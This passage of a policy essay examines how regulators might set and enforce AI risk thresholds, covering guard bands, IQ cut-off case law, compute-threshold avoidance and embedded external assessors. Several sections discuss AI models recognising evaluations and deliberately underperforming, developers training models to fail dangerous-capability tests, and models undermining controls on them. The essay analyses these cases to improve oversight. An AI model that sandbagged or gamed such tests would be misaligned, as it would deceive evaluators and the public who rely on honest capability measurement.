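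His doubt is hard to answer, because the step change he describes might not need a new model. If Mythos 5.2 fails mainly through poor judgement, an expert who learns to supply that judgement could get much more from the same weights six months after release. Anthropic's tests can show only what the participants managed in 16 hours with the methods available in November. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion rested on failures in human-run tests of this kind. Automated tests could be repeated every month as methods improve, but tests with human experts are too slow and expensive for that.

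Anthropic's safeguards limit the damage if a trigger misclassifies a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### What data would settle it

None of this yields an error rate for either kind of trigger, and neither would a regulator's ordinary records. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year. The regulator tests the 20 above its compute threshold and finds that 12 have a dangerous ability. Five models below the threshold also have it, but nobody tests them. The records would show eight needless triggers and no missed models, even though the threshold missed 5 of the 17 dangerous models, or 29%.

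If the regulator tested a random 100 of the 980 models below the line, it would have a 58% chance of missing all five dangerous ones. It would do better to spend most of its tests on models that score high on cheap benchmarks or were trained on data from a worrying field, and a few on models picked at random from the rest.

Measuring how often capability tests miss a model that has crossed a threshold requires a different method, because only a better test could expose the error. Developers keep the weights of their old models, so they could take every model they judged to be below a threshold in 2025, retest it with the tools and techniques of late 2026, and publish how many verdicts change. Since the models themselves haven't changed, each verdict that moves from below the threshold to above it would be a crossing the first tests missed, provided the testers rule out chance and keep the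 threshold fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic could start now, and retesting would cost far less than training a new model.

Measuring how often triggers are needless in biology will require more trials like Hong and colleagues'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate in their trial, a new one would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Counting progress through the smaller steps would require fewer people, but somebody would have to decide how many steps towards a virus amount to a dangerous ability.

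## Where to set the line when the measurement is uncertain

Better data would reduce the errors in capability tests but not eliminate them, so someone also has to decide which kind of error is more acceptable. A rule can require action only when a score reaches the dangerous level, or it can require action somewhat earlier and accept more false alarms. American courts have faced this choice over IQ tests in death penalty cases, where an error can lead to an unlawful execution.

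### The IQ cut-off cases

Since 2002 the US Constitution has barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability. Doctors diagnose this when a person has had both low intellectual functioning and difficulty coping with everyday life from an early age. Florida's courts required a prisoner to produce an IQ score of 70 or below before they would consider any other evidence. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so they rejected his claim.

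In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. Every IQ test has a standard error, which measures how much a person's score would typically vary if they took the test repeatedly. A score of 71 represents a range of about 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, but Florida had treated it as exact. The Court held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, which it took to reach up to 75, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence. It did not declare Hall disabled.

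Justice Alito objected in dissent that a state may require prisoners to prove their disability on the balance of probabilities. On an IQ test with a standard error of 2, someone who scores 74 has only about a 2.5% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below, and Alito thought the majority was accepting such small chances when the standard of proof requires more than 50%. His arithmetic is right, but a small chance can justify a hearing even if it isn't enough for the prisoner to win. His objection to the five-point margin was stronger, because the standard error of Hall's latest test was 2.16, which made the margin more than two standard errors.

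Texas later tried to narrow the range instead of ignoring it. A prisoner named Moore had scored 74, with a range of 69 to 79, and the state court discounted the lower end because he might have been depressed and had a motive to do badly. In *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2017) rejected this reasoning and required the state to consider his everyday functioning. The ruling is statistically odd, since evidence of poor effort should raise an estimate of someone's ability. It makes more sense as a limit on discretion, because a court that wants to dismiss half of a range can usually find a reason, and so could an AI developer with an unwelcome test result.

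Neither case settled how to combine several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. The lowest score had a standard error of 3, so his true IQ could have been 69. A federal trial court called the case close, also considered his schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh multiple scores, but dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding. The ruling in Smith's favour stands, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) lists the question as unresolved.

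Justice Sotomayor supported the dismissal, partly because none of the experts at trial had combined Smith's IQ scores by a formula. Alito, dissenting again, wanted workable rules. He would accept a composite score, the median (74 for Smith) or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster, but he rejected relying on the bottom of the error range around the lowest score. He imagined a prisoner with twelve scores, ten of them in the 90s or at 100, one in the 80s and one at 71, whose true IQ nobody would think was 70.

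Alito is right about that prisoner, but several scores give a more precise answer only if their errors are at least partly independent. The U.S. Supreme Court had warned in Hall's case that a flawed test, or one that examiners keep giving in the same flawed way, can repeatedly produce the same wrong score.

### Guard bands

Engineers have a general method for this problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international organisation for legal measurement, starts with the simplest rule, which is to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the measured value is right at the limit, that decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. A guard band, which is a gap between the true limit and the value at which one acts, makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely.

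The gap can guard against wrongly finding a violation or against missing one. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police ticket drivers only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more, so that they can be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. In another example, a factory protects its customers by rejecting even resistors that measure just inside the specification. Of every 100 resistors, 10 are bad, and inspection lets through one of these while rejecting seven of the 90 good ones.

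Consider a test of hacking ability on which models become dangerous at a true level of 60. The standard error is 5, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the developer acts only on scores of 60 or more, the test misses a model whose true level is 62 about 34% of the time. To miss a model exactly at the limit only 5% of the time, the developer has to act 1.645 standard errors lower:

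60 − 1.645 × 5 = 51.8

| Rule | Misses a model at 60 | Misses a model at 62 | Triggers needlessly for a model at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at 60** | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| **Act at 51.8** | 5% | 2% | 74% |
| **Act at 56.3 on the average of five runs** | 5% | 0.6% | 28% |

The option in the second row protects the public but burdens developers whose models are a little below the limit. The option in the third row is better for both groups because averaging five independent runs cuts the standard error from 5 to 5/√5, or about 2.2, so a narrower guard band gives the same protection.

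This works only if the developer reports the average. Suppose it reports the lowest of the five runs against a line of 60. The model at 62 then triggers the obligation only if all five scores reach 60, which happens 12% of the time (0.655^5), so the test misses it 88% of the time. Reporting the highest score misses that model only 0.5% of the time, but 58% of the time it needlessly triggers the obligation for the model at 55.

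Justice Alito would give more weight to a person's higher IQ scores, because the literature he cites in U.S. Supreme Court opinions holds that people can score below their ability but not above it. For AI, this reasoning applies more to differences between testing methods than to differences between repeated runs. If a model scores much higher with better tools, the higher score is closer to what it can do, whereas the best of five identical runs is partly luck. A sensible rule would average the repeated runs of each method and use the highest average. Whatever the rule is, the developer should commit to it before seeing the scores.

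### Deriving the line from costs

The 5% figure needs a justification, and the costs of the two errors can supply one. Let p be the probability, given the test result, that the model has crossed the limit. If the duties apply, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_needless. If they don't, it is p × C_missed. Applying the duties is the cheaper choice when

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

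If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a needless trigger, the probability of a crossing needed to trigger the obligation is 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, the balance-of-probabilities standard that Alito defended.

Turning a probability into a score requires a prior, which is a view of the model's likely level before the test. With a flat prior, which treats every level as equally likely, the true level is distributed around the measured score with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the true level exceeds 60 then reaches 5% at a measured score of 51.8, so the cost rule and the guard band give the same line.

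A different prior moves the line. If the developer expected a level of about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of a crossing reaches 5% when the model scores 58.4. If it expected 60, that score falls to 48.4. Sotomayor made a similar point in Smith's case, citing a professional body's view that when scores cluster far below the population average of 100, the true IQ may be lower still. A forecast based on earlier AI models is useful evidence, but a developer free to choose its own forecast could move the line by ten points, so a rule-maker should either set the forecast itself or require a flat prior.

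### What the calculation leaves out

Guard bands deal with random error. The OIML guide assumes that whoever took the measurement has already corrected for every significant bias they know about, and AI testers often can't do that. If the hacking test understates ability by 4 points, perhaps because of weak elicitation, the developer should act at 47.8 instead of 51.8. A developer that doesn't know about the bias and keeps the line at 51.8 will miss a model at the limit 20% of the time instead of 5%.

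Averaging repeated runs makes this worse, because it can leave the developer very confident of a wrong answer. With five runs and a line at 56.3, the same hidden bias causes the developer to miss a model at the limit 56% of the time. The extra runs shrink the random error, and the guard band with it, but they don't reduce the bias, so the narrower band no longer covers it.

Testers who know roughly how large the bias is can include their uncertainty about it when they set the line. If they estimate the bias at 4 points with a standard deviation of 3, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8, and the line falls to 46.4. If they have no idea how large the bias is, they can't calculate where to set the line, and they would do better to spend their money on stronger elicitation than on more runs.

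People also disagree about the costs. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a range for yearly damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion, with a central estimate of $500 billion. If the cost of a missed crossing is proportional to that damage, and the cost ratio is 19 at the central estimate, then the ratio ranges from 3.8 to 38 and the line drops from 55.9 to 50.3 as the ratio rises. A tenfold disagreement about harm therefore moves the line by less than six points, not much more than the 4-point bias does. That is a reason to focus more on the quality of the test than on the exact cost ratio.

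A wider disagreement would matter more. The same paper reports that victims told the FBI of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, and treats that figure as a lower bound. Anyone who took it as the total would set the line at 61.4, which is above the danger level.

The calculation also covers only the model's ability on the day of the test. If that ability can rise by 3 points before the next test, the line has to fall by another 3 points, to 48.8. Testing more often allows a smaller margin if ability grows smoothly, but a sudden jump of 15 points between tests would exceed any guard band a developer could tolerate.

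### Early warnings and graded duties

An early-warning test is an easier test that a model should pass before it becomes dangerous. It serves a similar purpose to a guard band but is more useful when the main test is very hard. For example, two models may both fail all ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a network, although one usually gets stuck at step 3 and the other at step 28. A warning set at 20 steps would separate them, but lowering the pass mark on completed attacks can't, because both scored zero.

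An early warning is reliable only if testers know how the easier task relates to the dangerous one. The warning may come years too early if the last twelve steps need a different skill, or too late to build any safeguards if models tend to acquire both abilities together. Testers can check the relationship on past models, but a new training method might change it.

The cost rule supports Heim and Koessler's view that a rough measure should trigger only light duties, because triggering those too early does little harm. When the rule is applied to each duty separately, C_missed is the harm the duty would prevent, and C_needless is the burden it imposes when it isn't needed. This table uses invented ratios to show how one test could have four lines, one for each duty.

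| Duty | Harm prevented relative to cost | Apply if the chance of a crossing exceeds | Apply at a score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notify the regulator and test again** | 99 to 1 | 1% | 48.4 |
| **Tighten security** | 19 to 1 | 5% | 51.8 |
| **Release only to vetted users** | 4 to 1 | 20% | 55.8 |
| **Pause development** | 1 to 1 | 50% | 60 |

With a single line at 51.8, a model that scores 51 triggers no obligations and one that scores 53 triggers all of them, although the difference is well within the test's error. Under the graded scheme, the two-point difference would add only the security duty. Hall's case has the same structure, since a score of 71 to 75 entitles a prisoner to a fuller inquiry and leaves the verdict open. The graded scheme also resembles the proposal in capacity law to require more evidence, but not more ability, when a patient's decision is dangerous.

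Graded duties have their own drawbacks. With four lines, a developer and a regulator have four things to dispute. A company might also treat the lighter duties as a substitute for the heavy one and never plan for a pause. The ratios are also judgements, so someone who thinks a pause would prevent 19 times as much harm as it causes should want the line for a pause set at 51.8.

### Who has to prove it

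The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists, among the open questions, how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Part of the answer is to decide who bears the burden of proof, which in this example amounts to setting a guard band, a margin between the threshold and the measured score that triggers the duties. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below 60, the duties apply from a measured score of 51.8. If a regulator must show with 95% confidence that the model is above 60, they apply from 68.2, much as with the speeding ticket. The regulator would then miss a model whose true score is 62 about 89% of the time.

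The burden of proof also affects the developer's incentive to measure well. If the developer has to prove safety, it gains from better measurement, because running the test five times instead of once cuts the chance that a model at 55 triggers the obligations needlessly from 74% to 28%. If the regulator has the burden, poor measurement helps the developer. With a standard error of 10, twice as large, the regulator could not act until a model scored 76.4. This difference strengthens the case for giving the burden to the developer, which already holds most of the evidence.

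OpenAI's policy of acting when it cannot rule out an ability puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify how confident the developer must be. Taken literally, it would cover almost every model, because the chance that a model has crossed the threshold never falls to zero. In practice, the company's leaders decide how much doubt is too much. A stated figure, even a rough one such as 5%, would let outsiders ask whether the company had applied the same standard to different models.

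### Why a line needs a route down

A cautious line catches many harmless models by design. If the duties can never lapse, those errors are permanent, and repeated testing adds more. A model whose true level is 45 has a 9% chance of scoring 51.8 or higher on one test. If the developer tests it every month and a single high score triggers the duties, it has a 67% chance of triggering them within a year, assuming the measurement errors are independent.

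Ending the duties should take more evidence than triggering them, though. If one score below the line were enough to end them, a developer could retest until it got one. In the running example, a single score of 51.8 might trigger the duties, and the developer could end them with an average below 56.3 over five new runs. That would release 72% of models whose true score is 55, but only 5% of those whose true score is at the limit. If the first attempt failed, later runs should be averaged with the first five instead of replacing them.

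The danger level can also turn out to be wrong, or change as defences improve. The IQ cut-off has moved too. According to Alito's dissent in Hall's case at the U.S. Supreme Court, a leading American professional body raised its figure from 70 to a range of about 70 to 75 in 1992, then returned to about 70 ten years later. Without a procedure for such corrections, an AI rule would leave companies with duties that nobody could still justify.

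Letting developers reverse a finding with better evidence should make them more willing to report that a model has crossed the line, because they have less reason to resist a finding that isn't permanent. A developer can drop a needless safeguard at any time, but it can't recall published weights, so the decision to publish them calls for a lower line than any other decision.

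## How developers and models can game each kind of trigger

A guard band allows for accidental errors, but a margin of a few points won't stop a developer from producing errors on purpose, which it has a reason to do if it could lose weeks of training or a launch date. Under a compute threshold, the developer can plan its training so that the counted compute stays low. Under a capability test, it can make the model perform badly, or report only the runs in which it did.

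### Staying under a compute threshold

The simplest way to stay under 10^26 operations is to stop training at 9 × 10^25 and accept a slightly weaker model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because developers of the most advanced models can't cut training compute much without making those models less capable. Avoiding the threshold this way does little harm, since the public gets a weaker model.

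Gaming a compute threshold is harmful when it lowers the compute counted without reducing the model's capability. The EU guidelines and SB 53 already cover some ways of doing this.

| Way of lowering the count | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training in several stages** | Count every stage | Counts every stage |
| **Sharing the training between companies** | Generally count all compute that contributed to the model | Looks at what each developer used itself |
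| **Learning from a larger model's answers** | Count generating private answers, but not training the larger model | Mentions neither |
| **Computing more at the time of use** | Don't count it | Doesn't count it |
| **Modifying somebody else's model** | Normally treat it as a new model only above a third of the original compute | Covers the modifier only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |

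Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to a second company, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but on a literal reading of SB 53 neither company is a frontier developer. SB 53 does add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

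The biggest gap is probably that developers can shift computation from training to the time of use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that methods applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26. The article suggests a safety buffer to allow for such gains. California would have to lower its threshold to 2 × 10^25 to allow for a fivefold gain. For a thirtyfold gain, it would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cover a great many harmless models.

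All these techniques also have legitimate uses, such as producing a small model that is cheap to run. So when a model is just below a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money. Many developers also don't publish their training compute, which makes it hard to know which models are near a threshold.

Nvidia provided a clearer case when it modified its AI chips to avoid US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 ran at 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400 but was otherwise nearly the same chip. It later slowed a stronger chip in the same way to make the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The sales were legal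 and public, yet the government took a year to rewrite the rule.

### What firms and banks do near a line

In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50. The economists estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest burden produced a large cluster of firms just below the threshold.

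Some of the firms in that cluster were probably bigger than they said. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared firms' self-reported headcounts with payroll records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the cluster. For AI, this suggests checking a developer's reported compute against records that someone else keeps, such as cloud bills.

American banks faced similar thresholds after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. At $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run annual stress tests, came under a new consumer regulator and lost some of its income from debit card fees. At $50 billion, it faced stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the bunching of banks below these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. The estimated cost was substantial but well below what the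 banks claimed. A regulator could use the same method to test AI developers' claims that a duty is ruinous.

Banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, also lobbied for a higher threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, leaving the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the lighter rules. Successful lobbying of this kind exempts every company below the new threshold at once, without requiring any of them to conceal anything.

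How much AI developers will bunch just below a compute threshold depends on how heavy the duties above it are. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, going from 9 × 10^25 operations to SB 53's threshold of 10^26 costs about $7 million in chips. SB 53's duties for startups are so light that avoiding them hardly justifies giving up a better model. The EU's duties are heavier, so bunching is more likely below its threshold of 10^25.

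### Getting a low score on a capability test

A developer can get a low score without falsifying any results by choosing narrow tests. If its hacking threshold covers attacks on whole networks but the developer tests only whether the model can find flaws in single programs, a model that is good at moving between machines will look less dangerous than it is.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because any tester could have tried harder. If a tester picks poor scaffolding, which OpenAI calls the harness, the score may reflect the harness more than the model. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". That is the right setting, but the result is an upper bound only with respect to reasoning effort, since a better harness or fine-tuning could still raise the score.

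A developer can also run good tests and report the results selectively. Reporting the lowest score from five runs would hide most models just over a limit. Testing an early version of the model and releasing a later one would have the same effect.

Training on the test usually raises scores, which doesn't help a developer trying to stay below a capability threshold but does help in tests of safeguards, where the developer wants a high score. Suppose a regulator checks every year whether a model refuses the same 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer could train the model on those requests until it refuses 99% of them, even if it refuses only 80% of new ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that developers can also train a model to do badly on known tests of dangerous abilities.

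Commercial pressure somewhat limits how much developers can understate a model's abilities. Customers want models that are good at coding, so developers advertise how well their models find bugs. A developer that also reports poor hacking results has to explain the discrepancy. This check doesn't exist for biological weapons, because customers aren't looking for that ability.

Finally, a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it. When Anthropic removed its entry-level researcher threshold, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was avoiding an obligation or dropping a bad test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation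 and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

When a threshold is worded vaguely, a company can interpret it more generously instead of redefining it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because the companies relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The scores cover what the policies promise, not what the companies do, so a company with a poor score may behave better than its policy requires. The low scores are still a problem because outsiders can hold a company only to its policy.

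Redefinition would be easier to see if, whenever a company changed a threshold, it applied both the old and the new wording to its next two models and published both results. If the old threshold was badly designed, the company could explain why the old result was wrong.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015 with software that recognised an official emissions test. The test followed a published pattern of speeds in a laboratory, so the software could identify it from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

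Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then spent over a year questioning Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

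Independent researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars in conditions that the company did not control. More laboratory tests would have missed it, because the cars would have passed every one. The equivalent for AI is to test a model in a setting that looks like ordinary use, with tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

This will be harder with AI models, because ordinary use will reveal much less about their dangerous abilities. A dirty car pollutes whenever somebody drives it, but a model that can build a cyberattack may show no sign of it in millions of ordinary conversations.

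### Feigned failure in people and models

People can game a mental capacity assessment to produce either a pass or a fail. A relative who hopes to inherit may rehearse the right answers with a confused man before a solicitor visits to change his will. A sensible assessor therefore sees the man alone and rewords the questions. A criminal defendant may instead pretend to be too ill to stand trial. Vincent Gigante, the head of a New York Mafia family, wandered around his neighbourhood in a bathrobe for decades, and several psychiatrists judged him mentally ill. Former associates described him as lucid, and in 2003 he admitted that he had been pretending.

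Psychologists have tests for deliberate underperformance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person sees 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair. Somebody who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 15 or fewer correctly is about 1 in 300, so a score of 15 suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. Few people fake so crudely, so the usual cut-off is 45, because even people with considerable memory problems rarely score lower. This cut-off works because psychologists have tested many people whose impairments they were sure about, but nobody has a comparable group of AI models known to lack an ability.

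A model can also distort a test without its developer intending it. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two, which makes a low score less reliable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the main limits of testing a finished model from outside. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness, though these signs don't show that it held anything back.

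The effect on a low score can be large. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it has the ability, it will still fail the test 10% of the time through bad luck. If it lacks the ability, it will always fail. After a failure, the chance that it has the ability is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would underperform in any test it recognised. An able model then fails 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the chance that a failing model has the ability rises to 22%. Even repeating the test enough times to eliminate bad luck would only lower that chance to about 17%.

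No number of failed tests could therefore bring the probability that this model has the ability below 5%, the threshold that applies if missing the ability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Its developer would need separate evidence that a model with the ability would have shown it, for example from the model's internal workings or its behaviour during training. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't get one by hiding an ability.

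### Assessors from outside

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that assessors should work inside the companies that develop the models. It points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. The two leading American developers have recently begun to allow this kind of access.

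Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. That review could reveal tests that are too narrow, but only among those that measure how models behave.

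None of the four is mainly responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. These assessments could still help with thresholds indirectly. If Apollo Research found good evidence that models don't covertly work against their developers, testers could trust a low score more.

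The assessors also have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that, according to the head of another research group, only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo Research from answering its main questions.

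The publication terms are better than the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends going further, with continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns.

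Even a thorough audit can't yet rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule it out only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible and the best current practice reaches only the lowest.

### Who chooses the assessor

A company that picks its own assessor can pick a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

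Pollution control provides good experimental evidence on this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants in that group cut their pollution.

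Measuring smoke is much simpler than measuring a model's abilities, so the same reform might achieve less in AI. But the incentive is the same, and assigning auditors to companies requires no scientific advances. Brundage and colleagues propose related measures, including standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that oversees the auditors.

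The audits now planned don't assign auditors at random. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but companies will hire their own auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the question is a good one.

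The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for verification to have a legal basis. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of a statutory power for the government to obtain access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when companies cooperate, and the committee notes that this guarantees nothing. A company that expects a bad result can therefore decline the test.

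### Surprise tests, penalties and rules against avoidance

Unannounced tests make it harder for developers to prepare a model for an inspection. A regulator could open an ordinary customer account, run tests it has never published, and compare the results with what the developer reported. This works only for released models and measures them with their safeguards on. For unreleased models, the regulator would need the right to choose the test date and model version, and to use its own tools.

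Penalties have to be large when detection is unlikely. A company that cares only about money will hide a result if the saving exceeds the penalty times the chance of getting caught. If avoiding a delay is worth $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter the company. SB 53 forbids large developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would come to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion in its main American settlement.

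Large penalties can also discourage a developer from correcting an honest mistake, so a regulator should impose much smaller penalties on developers that promptly report their own errors. Protecting whistleblowers helps too, because it raises the chance of detection without extra testing.

An anti-avoidance clause covers developers who obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to stay under that amount, even if the money was obtained legally. A similar AI rule could forbid dividing a training run between companies to avoid a threshold. Purpose would be hard to prove because the same techniques also save money. It would usually be better to change how training is counted, for example by adding up all the training behind a model regardless of who did it, and to keep the anti-avoidance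 clause for schemes that nobody foresaw.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* also mentions monitoring compute use below the threshold, so that a regulator can notice training runs that were split to stay under it. It warns that data centres could move to less regulated countries. Rules based on where a model is sold, like the EU's, reduce the benefit of moving.

### Which kind of gaming is easier to detect

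False reports of compute are easier to detect than weak tests of ability. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, and it leaves bills, electricity records and logs that many people have seen. A half-hearted test may leave nothing unusual in the records, because the gaming consists of work the testers didn't do. Two honest teams can also get different scores, so a developer with a low score can say that its methods differed.

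A developer can often stay under a compute threshold without reporting anything false. It can train a model on a larger model's answers, or shift computation from training to use, and an inspector who saw everything it did could still find no violation. A sound test of ability would catch the resulting model however the developer had built it. Better records therefore help a lot in preventing false compute reports, but they do very little to stop legal avoidance, which requires a new definition or a second trigger.

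Regulators could measure avoidance by collecting confidential compute figures for every model above, say, a third of the threshold and looking for a cluster just below the threshold, as economists did with French firms. This would be slow because few models are that close to it. Suppose 40 models would normally fall near the threshold, half on each side, and 30% of those above it move below. The split would be 26 to 14, which chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies only about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, most of them not close to it, so a clear answer might take several years.

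An outside team could check for gaming of capability tests by retesting the same models with its own methods. If developers were just worse at elicitation, the outside team's scores would be higher by about the same amount for every model. If developers were gaming the thresholds, the gap would be widest for models they had scored just below a threshold. A regulator would need the developers' original scores and either the models' weights or supervised access to them. It would also have to choose which models to retest.
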